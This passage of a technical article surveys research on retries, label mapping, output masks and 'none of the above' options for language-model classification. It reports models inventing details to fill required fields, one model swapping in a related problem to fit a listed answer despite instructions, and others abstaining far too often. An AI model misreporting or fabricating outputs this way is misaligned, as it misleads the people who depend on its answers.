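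The share that fitted the schema was 100% for PydanticAI and LangGraph, 99.8% for DSPy, 38.8% for both Agno and the plain version, and 32.8% for CrewAI. These figures probably don't measure the quality of the libraries. The plain version scored 100% in a smaller test of 25 examples, but in the main test it scored exactly 33.3% on three of the five tasks, as would happen if one of three runs of each task worked and the other two failed for a technical reason.

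An automatic scorer flagged 35% of the replies that did fit as less than fully correct, including 642 of 1,194 in the extraction task and 175 of 551 in the routing task. One wrong field is enough for a flag, and nobody has reviewed the flags by hand, so the share with serious errors is probably lower.

### How much another attempt helps

If each attempt has an independent chance $v$ of giving a valid reply, the chance of getting at least one in $k$ attempts is

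$$1 - (1 - v)^k$$

With $v = 90\%$, three attempts give a valid reply 99.9% of the time.

The formula assumes that every input is equally hard. Suppose instead that 80 of the shop's 100 messages always get a valid reply and the other 20 get one half the time. The average for a single attempt is still 90%. But after three attempts, $20 \times 0.5^3 = 2.5$ messages still have no valid reply, which is 25 times as many as the formula predicts. In general, the success rate is

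$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - v_i)^k$$

where $v_i$ is the chance for input $i$. For more than one attempt, this is never higher than the simple formula with the average $v$, and it is lower whenever the inputs differ. The easy inputs succeed early, so the later attempts go mostly to the hard ones.

In an extreme case from Shapiro and colleagues' smaller test, CrewAI gave a valid reply for 60% of the examples both with and without retries, although retries raised the average number of calls from 1 to 2.2. The average would be 2.2 if every failing example used four calls and failed each time. If each attempt had independently had a 60% chance of success, four attempts would have raised the success rate to 97%.

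*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) gives a similar comparison for a coding agent that solved 33.2% of its tasks on the first attempt. If its attempts had been independent, it would have solved 86.7% within five tries, but it solved 49.5%. Each retry started afresh, so the gap arose because the same tasks stayed hard, not because earlier failures were left in the conversation.

Yang also argues that leaving a failed attempt in the conversation makes the next one worse. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. A second agent solved 76.1% of its tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. Yang used the second figure to set the one free parameter in his一model, so the model's almost exact match to both figures was guaranteed. Hard tasks could explain the shortfall here too.

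Verma's loop did much better, repairing 679 of 704 failed first attempts. All 475 of Haiku's first attempts failed because they included a fence, even though the prompt had asked for none. After the error message, 240 of the second attempts passed. Verma did not compare this with retries that lacked error messages, but Haiku probably would not have improved without them, since it had failed every first attempt.

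More attempts also don't make the accepted answers more accurate. Suppose each attempt gives the right label 80% of the time, a wrong but permitted one 10% of the time and an invented one 10% of the time, whatever the message:

| | Right | Wrong but permitted | No valid reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Up to three attempts | 88.8% | 11.1% | 0.1% |

In both rows, one accepted label in nine is wrong. As *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) points out, improving that share requires a different way of generating or checking answers. (With independent attempts like these, retrying is the rejection sampling described earlier, which keeps the model's own ratio of right to wrong.)

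### What to put in the error message

Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, tested different error messages on 50 small text adventure games. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, such as "go east" and "open chest". If a command was impossible at that point, the model received an error message and wrote a new plan, with at most four calls per game. These are the numbers of games solved:

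| Error message | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The command is not allowed | 14 | 8 |
| Which command failed and where | 18 | 9 |
| The same, plus a list of allowed commands | 35 | 29 |
| The same information in JSON fields | 36 | 29 |

Nearly all of the gain came from listing the allowed commands. In a smaller set of 15 games, raising the limit from four calls to eight did not increase the number of games solved with the bare message. With the allowed commands listed, Qwen solved one more game at the higher limit and Llama solved two more.

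For the shop, this suggests replacing "invalid label" with "`damaged-item` is not a permitted label; choose `billing`, `delivery` or `returns`". The gain might be smaller than in the games, because the shop's prompt already lists its labels. In the games, the allowed commands changed with every move, so the message probably gave the model new information.

Showing a model its mistake can also backfire. In the search tasks in *Failing to Explore* (2026), retrying silently after an invalid query worked better than returning an error, because models that saw their invalid query often repeated it. The two studies used different tasks and messages, so it isn't clear when a silent retry is better. A loop could try both by making one silent retry at a temperature above zero and then sending a message that lists the options.

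A low limit on attempts seems reasonable. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to ten repairs in six programming setups. The first three or four repairs produced most of the gain, and the fifth raised the success rate by less than 1% in five of the six setups. Repairing a program can introduce new faults, so a simple choice of label may need even fewer attempts.

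How often a model needs retries depends heavily on the model and the task. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), which tests how well models imitate random processes, asked again whenever a reply was unreadable or outside the permitted range. In the category where the format was hardest to follow, Llama-3.2-1B needed at least one retry on 68.6% of calls and GPT-5.4 needed none. But capable models can need retries too. In another category, Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed them on 10.9% of calls, one of the highest rates there.

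### Mapping a reply to the nearest label

A program can try to match the invalid answer to a permitted label instead of asking the model again. The safest method is to ignore harmless differences, such as code fences, extra spaces or capitals, and otherwise require an exact match. This matches ` Returns` to `returns` but leaves `Return request.` unmatched.

Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options*, compared looser methods on about 2,000 replies to multiple-choice questions. Their rule-based program splits each option into its number and its wording, and counts how much of each appears in the reply. It returns no match if nothing appears or two options tie. They also trained small language models to judge whether a reply matches an option. These are the shares of replies that each method handled correctly:

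| Method | Psychology questionnaire | Science questions | Exam questions with 2 to 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 96% | 90% | 74% |
| Best trained design overall | 90% | 83% | 65% |

The simple rules performed best on all three sets, but they mishandled about a quarter of the replies to the exam questions. Those replies were longer and more often contained no clear answer.

Much of the difficulty is recognising when a reply matches no option. The questionnaire's scale runs from "1. never or seldom" to "5. very often", and options 2 and 4 have no wording. The reply "seldom" can only mean option 1. But "often" could mean 4 or 5, and "4. very often" combines the number of one option with the wording of another. Annotators marked both as having no match. Three of the four trained designs never returned "no match" for the science or exam questions, although 22% of the exam replies matched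 no option.

Matches can also be based on spelling. *Hierarchical Text Classification with LLM-Refined Taxonomies* (2026) uses edit distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. This works well for typing errors such as `retruns`. A person checks each close match, and the program discards the rest.

Comparing embeddings (the lists of numbers mentioned earlier) to pick the label closest in meaning to the reply covers more replies but is riskier, because some label is always the closest, even when none fits.

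*Taxonomy-Aligned Risk Extraction from 10-K Filings with Autonomous Improvement Using LLMs* (Dolphin, Dursun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this goes wrong. A model picked out passages about risk in company reports, and a program matched each passage to the nearest of 140 categories. A second model rated 32.1% of 16,615 matches poor or very poor. The task is harder than the shop's because the first model never saw the categories. The ratings also come from a model rather than from people.

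Dolphin and colleagues report that the similarity score alone was not enough to identify bad matches. They instead kept only the matches that a second model rated good or excellent, which adds a model call for each match. Their finding weakens the case for a similarity threshold like the one in *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity*.

Mapping an invalid answer to the nearest permitted label can hide an error. Suppose a customer writes that the courier sent a parcel back because of a wrong address, and the model answers `returned-to-sender`, which is not on the shop's list. Without mapping, the program reports an invalid label and a person sends the message to `delivery`. With mapping, the program probably chooses `returns` because the words are similar. The message then goes to the returns desk, which has no return to process, and the final record doesn't show that the model answered outside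 the option set.

The totals can mislead in the same way. If 50 of 10,000 replies have invented labels and the mapping is right for 35 of them, the reported out-of-set rate falls from 0.5% to zero, but the other 15 messages now have permitted but wrong labels, mixed in with the model's ordinary mistakes.

The shop should therefore log the raw reply next to the final label, along with the option set in force at the time and the rule that changed the reply. Dolphin and colleagues also keep the model's original wording in their output. With this log, the shop can check a sample of the mappings by hand. If `returned-to-sender` keeps appearing, the shop can add a fixed rule that maps that label to `delivery`.

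## What should happen when no permitted answer is right?

An invented label is sometimes the most useful reply a model can give. Suppose a customer tells the shop that somebody has logged into their account and changed the address. The shop's labels are `billing`, `delivery` and `returns`, and none of them covers a stolen account. The model's probabilities might look like this:

| Label | On the list? | No mask | With a mask |
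|---|---|---|---|
| `account-security` | No | 80% | 0% |
| `delivery` | Yes | 9% | 75% |
| `billing` | Yes | 2% | 17% |
| `returns` | Yes | 1% | 8% |
| Anything else | No | 8% | 0% |

Without a mask, the program usually receives `account-security`, finds no such queue and passes the message to a person. A mask most likely sends the message to the delivery desk instead, where somebody may confirm the thief's address. The label is valid, so checking it against the list won't catch the mistake, and the reply doesn't show that the model put 88% of its probability outside the option set. The proof that masking can't lower expected accuracy doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the option set contains the right answer.

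### A missing answer limits every method

If 5% of the shop's messages fit none of its labels, no way of choosing a label can be right more than 95% of the time. In general,

$$P(\text{right}) = P(\text{listed}) \times P(\text{right} \mid \text{listed}) \leq P(\text{listed})$$

where "listed" means that the right answer is in the option set.

This limit can be severe when a program builds the list. Wang (2026), in *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking*, studied recommenders in which a retrieval program picks 100 items from a catalogue and a language model reorders them. Across eight datasets, the 100 items included only 2% to 19% of the items that users went on to choose. For Amazon's film catalogue the figure was 2.95%, so even a perfect model could put the right film first for only about 3 users in 100.

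Some researchers add the right item to the list before they test a model, which hides the effect of a missing answer. When Wang used the lists that retrieval actually produced, scores on three Amazon catalogues were 92% to 95% lower. None of the language models, which had up to 671 billion parameters, clearly beat a conventional recommender based on what similar users chose. The test is strict, since a list that lacks the user's next choice may still contain good suggestions. But the results suggest checking the list of options before the model. For the stolen account, adding a fourth label would help more than using a better model.

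### Two options, both wrong

Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, gave models simple sums with two wrong answers, such as 0 + 0 with the options 1 and 4. The prompt told the model to respond only with A or B. A reply earned credit if it pointed out that neither option was right or gave the correct sum, so every credited reply was an out-of-set answer. These are the shares of credited replies for some of the models:

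| Model | Warned that the answer may be missing | No guidance | Told to choose even if both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100% | 42.5% | 91.5% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, base version | 100% | 99% | 95.5% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, trained on human preferences | 53% | 16% | 16% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every sum right when one of the two options was correct, so they weren't failing at arithmetic. Their results in the last column may not show a failure at all, since they did as they were told. A base model, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions, may also earn credit by ignoring the demand for A or B and writing the sum. Further training didn't always reduce the score. DeepSeekMath-7B's score with no guidance fell from 92% to 12% after instruction training, then rose to 100% after preference training.

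Still, when Góral and colleagues replaced the numbers with random nouns such as "chair" and "apple", GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku always chose one of the nouns.

### Removing the right option from questions a model can solve

In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) took maths questions with ten options, removed the right one, and let newer models answer ABSTAIN. The prompt set the score at 4 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and told the model to abstain if no choice was correct.

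They first discarded 119 of 1,237 questions that had a wrong answer key or a second option that could also be right. (Removing the ratio "1:04" from one list would have left "15:60", which is the same ratio.) The other 1,118 questions gave these results:

| Model | Accuracy with the right option listed | Abstained after its removal | Chose a wrong option on questions it reliably solved |
|---|---|---|---|
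| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 88.4% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 79.3% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 90.1% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 69.0% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 47.8% | 45.5% |

A model that can't identify the correct answer also can't detect its removal, so a wrong choice might only reflect a lack of knowledge. To check this, Kim and Jung used the last column for the questions each model had answered correctly in all three runs with the full list. For GPT-5, that was 1,080 of the 1,118 questions. It still chose a wrong option 10.2% of the time on those questions, compared with 11.6% on all of them, so lack of knowledge explains little of the failure.

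Two replies from GPT-5-mini show what can happen instead. In one, the model calculated a sum of about 1.582 and picked 1.618 as the closest option because 1.581 was no longer listed. In the other, it calculated the answer as 3, noted that 3 was missing, and switched to a related problem whose answer, 6, was on the list. A student who suspects a misprint in an exam might do the same, but this prompt included instructions for what to do if no option fitted.

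Changing the penalty for a wrong answer to −0.5 or −2 moved the rates in the last column by at most 1.5 percentage points for the six models tested, but this is a narrow range of penalties. If a wrong answer loses $c$ points, guessing beats abstaining on average whenever the chance of being right is above $c/(4+c)$. That threshold is 11%, 20% or 33% for penalties of 0.5, 1 or 2 points, so guessing might still be the better choice even when there are signs of a mistake in the model's working. A penalty of 40 would raise the threshold to 91% and might have more effect.

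The instruction mattered more. When the prompt gave only the scoring rule, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 31.2% of the questions it reliably solved, compared with 9.1% when the prompt also said that all the choices might be wrong. GPT-4.1-nano's rate fell from 75.7% to 45.5%. Telling models to abstain if unsure worked less well, and GPT-4.1-mini did worse with it than with the scoring rule alone. The shop should therefore write "if no label fits, answer `none`" rather than "if you are unsure, answer `none`".

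Abstaining when the right option is missing may be easier in maths than in other subjects. On 340 questions from a mix of subjects, GPT-5-mini scored 94.0% when the right option was listed but abstained only 53.5% of the time when it wasn't. In maths, a model can compute the answer and see that it isn't listed. In other subjects, it may have to compare the options with each other, and one of them will always look best. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes that models often answer multiple-choice questions this way.

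### Recognising an impossible question and answering anyway

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, looked for internal signs that models detect impossible questions. They used maths and code questions that break a formal rule. For example, the cotangent of −540° is undefined, but models sometimes answered 0.

Du and Hu could usually tell impossible questions from answerable ones by looking at a model's hidden state just before it began to answer. In eleven models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, they took the average difference between the hidden states for the two kinds of question as a direction, then scored new questions by how far their hidden states pointed along it. An impossible question scored higher than an answerable one about 94% of the time.

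They then compared this direction with the one linked to refusing harmful requests. The cosine between the two averaged 0.087, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are perpendicular. So the mechanism these models use to refuse harmful requests seems to make little use of the signal that a question has no answer. The models may have other ways of declining that Du and Hu did not measure.

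To test whether the signal could affect behaviour, the researchers added it to the hidden state while the model wrote. This made Mistral-7B treat answerable questions as invalid 33 to 35 points more often than adding a random direction did. Subtracting the signal made it treat impossible questions as invalid less often. The method worked less well in the other three models and failed for Qwen3-14B on maths.

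These questions have no answer, whereas Kim and Jung's have one that isn't listed. Nobody has shown that the same signal appears in both cases. But the GPT-5-mini reply fits the same description, since the model noted that 3 was missing and answered anyway.

### Plausible options are harder to reject

*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested three decision models, which return a probability for each listed option instead of writing text. When every option was wrong and the list had no "none of the above", the top option still received an average probability of 0.49 to 0.87, depending on model and task. The probabilities must add up to 1 across the list, so a high one may only mean that the other options looked worse. Rejecting answers below a confidence threshold would therefore miss many of these cases.

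Munot then added "none of the above" as the only correct choice. How often the models picked it depended on the wrong options around it:

| Wrong options in the list | Share choosing "none of the above" |
|---|---|
| Random tools or passages taken from other questions | 93% to 100% |
| The misleading passages supplied with the same question | 79% to 88% |
| Articles of the European human rights convention, for cases with no violation | 7% to 37% |

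GPT-6 Luna Decisions refused to process nearly half of the random lists, so its figures cover only the rest. The legal cases are probably hard because the facts of a complaint usually concern one of the articles, even if nobody violated it. Models that read images show a similar pattern. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), two models almost always chose "none of the above" when the wrong options came from unrelated subjects, but did badly on harder lists.

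A shop that tests its escape option on spam will therefore overestimate how well it works. The stolen-account message is a better test because it mentions an address and so resembles a delivery problem.

### Adding "none of these" to the list

The simplest design is to add a label for cases where no other label is right, but models tend to choose it too rarely. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct answer with "None of the above" in a large set of exam questions. Scores for 28 models fell by roughly 30% to 50%. DeepSeek-V3, for example, fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. The wording also mattered. GPT-4o mini scored 37.6% when the option was "Answer not found" and 49.4% when it said that none of the options was correct.

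Training can correct this, but it can also lower scores on other questions. Tam and colleagues trained an 8B Llama model on pairs of right and wrong replies to questions with a "none" option. Its score rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none" was correct, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when "none" was wrong, presumably because the model now chose it too often.

A "none of the above" option can also draw a model away from the right answer without any training. Adding it lowered the accuracy of one image model, InternVL2.5-8B, from 61.4% to 55.7% when the right answer was still listed.

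Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measured both kinds of error on reading questions. In one version, the prompt allowed "none" but the list of options didn't include it. In the other, "none of these" was a listed option. Listing it cut the share of unanswerable questions that Qwen3-32B answered anyway from 99.3% to 52.2%. It also raised the share of answerable questions that the model declined from 0% to 10.9%. (The first version also pooled the options of five questions into one list, so the printed option may not account for the whole difference.)

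Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often no label fits. Let $q$ be the share of messages with no right label, and let a wrong label cost $k$ times as much as an unnecessary "none". With the Qwen3-32B figures, listing the option pays off if

$$0.471\,k\,q > 0.109\,(1 - q)$$

If the two errors are equally bad ($k = 1$), $q$ has to be above 19%. If a wrong label is five times as bad as the other error, $q$ only has to be above 4.4%. The real thresholds are probably lower, since the model would have got some of the declined questions wrong anyway.

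### One escape option with two meanings

Some models decline far more readily. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, wrote 194 questions from Arctic research papers and gave each a list that included "I abstain from answering". Eight recent models answered every question with the right answer listed and again with a wrong one in its place. For four of them, the published scores imply roughly these results:

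| Model | Right answer listed: right | Wrong | Abstained | Right answer removed: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 3% | 63% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 19% | 36% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 38% | 6% | 10% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58% | 42% | 0.2% | 2% |

Removing the right answer raised the abstention rate by only 5 percentage points on average across the eight models, and the increase was statistically clear for just two of them. A high abstention rate therefore doesn't show that a model detects when the right answer is missing. Astra's frequent abstention kept its rate of wrong choices to about 3% when the right answer was listed, but that rate rose to 26% when the answer was removed.

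Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false if the right answer was on the list. That seems harsh, because a model that doesn't know an obscure finding has good reason to decline. "Abstain" is ambiguous because it can mean either that none of the options is right or that the model can't tell which one is. No expert in the field checked the questions, so some of the listed answers may also be wrong.

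The shop could separate the two with the labels `no_label_fits` and `unclear`. The stolen account belongs under `no_label_fits`, and if similar messages keep arriving, the shop needs a new label. A message that says only "please help, it still isn't sorted" belongs under `unclear`, and somebody should ask the customer for details. None of these studies tested whether models can use two such labels reliably.

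### What a mask does to the escape option

Including the escape option in the mask makes it available, but the mask can still make it less likely. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, gave small Qwen3 models ten tools and asked which one suited a request, or `None`. With a mask, the models could write only a tool's name or `None`. The English results were:

| Model | Correctly declined: no mask | With a mask | Right tool: no mask | With a mask |
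|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 65.0% | 35.5% | 26.0% | 43.0% |
| 1.7B | 77.0% | 50.5% | 33.8% | 45.0% |
| 4B | 57.0% | 48.2% | 12.9% | 72.5% |

The masked models named the right tool more often but declined correctly less often. A mask also prevents a model from explaining its answer, so Lee ran a third version in which the unmasked model stopped at the end of its first line. The shorter reply accounted for 6 points of the 0.6B model's 29.5-point fall in correct declining, and the mask accounted for the rest. Most of the 4B model's gain in tool choice came from the shorter reply.

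The effect wasn't universal. In Korean, shortening the reply lowered the smallest model's rate of correct declining by 20 points. The mask restored 19.5 of those points, mainly by making unreadable replies readable.

The distortion described earlier may be one cause of the English losses. If the mask blocks the start of "No suitable tool", little of that answer's probability may pass to `None`. Lee's exploratory analysis is consistent with this, since the losses rose steeply once more than about 48% of the first token's probability fell on blocked tokens.

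### Escape values and a separate field

A schema with several required fields can force a model to invent facts as well as labels. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, showed models a social media post with 12,400 likes and no visible replies, then asked how people had reacted. Any description of the replies was an invention. These are the shares of answers that contained one:

| Model | Prose | JSON with an escape value in every field | JSON with required fields and no escape |
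|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 clearly detected that it had no replies to describe, and adding an escape value solved the problem. The nine open-weight models mostly did not use that value. A mask that allowed it didn't help either. With the mask, none of five open models used the value for the mood field in 40 trials each.

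Haiku got 0% in the last column, but it refused in prose all 40 times, and a program would treat each one as a broken reply. A mask that enforced the schema would have blocked the refusals.

Usman repeated the test with support tickets whose phone calls nobody had transcribed. When the fields were required, GPT-5.5 filled in the customer's mood every time, for example with "frustrated". But it never invented a customer quote, because that field accepted text and it could write "no quote available". The mood field was an enum with no equivalent option.

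The shop could instead put the decision to decline in a field of its own:

```json
{
  "status": "no_label_fits",
  "label": null
}
```

The `status` field comes first, so the model decides whether any label fits before it writes one. The program reads `label` only if the status is `ok`. A separate field keeps the reason for declining out of the list of queues and leaves room for a second status such as `unclear`. The refusal field in OpenAI's interface is for safety refusals, so it doesn't serve this purpose. The two fields can contradict each other, for example with a status of `ok` and an empty label, so a validator has to check them together. Opus 4.8 wrote something similar unprompted for the untranscribed tickets, returning JSON with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. But Usman did not compare a separate field with an escape value, so it's unknown which one models use better.

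### Reasoning before the label

A model that has to answer immediately has little chance to detect that no option is correct. When Kim and Jung asked for an answer with no explanation, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's abstention rate fell from 83.8% to 18.4%, and GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 69.0% to 41.6%. Both models' accuracy on the original questions also dropped by more than 40 points, so they abstained less partly because they could no longer do the maths. GPT-5-mini, which reasons internally before it replies, hardly changed.

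A rigid schema may hurt small models' answers most. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that these models have to fit their reasoning into field names, brackets and quoted strings, and warns of "wrong answer, valid schema". Letting the model reason freely before it gives the masked label, as suggested earlier, avoids this problem but takes longer.

Reasoning first doesn't guarantee that the label will follow from the reasoning, as GPT-5-mini's switch to a related problem shows. The shop could also hide the labels until the model has described the message's topic in its own words, so that the list can't influence the description. A second step would then match the description to a label or report that none fits. This takes another model call, and the matching can go wrong in the ways described earlier. But if the second step sent the message about the stolen account to `delivery`, the log would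 still hold a description such as "customer reports unauthorised access", and somebody checking a sample could spot the mismatch.
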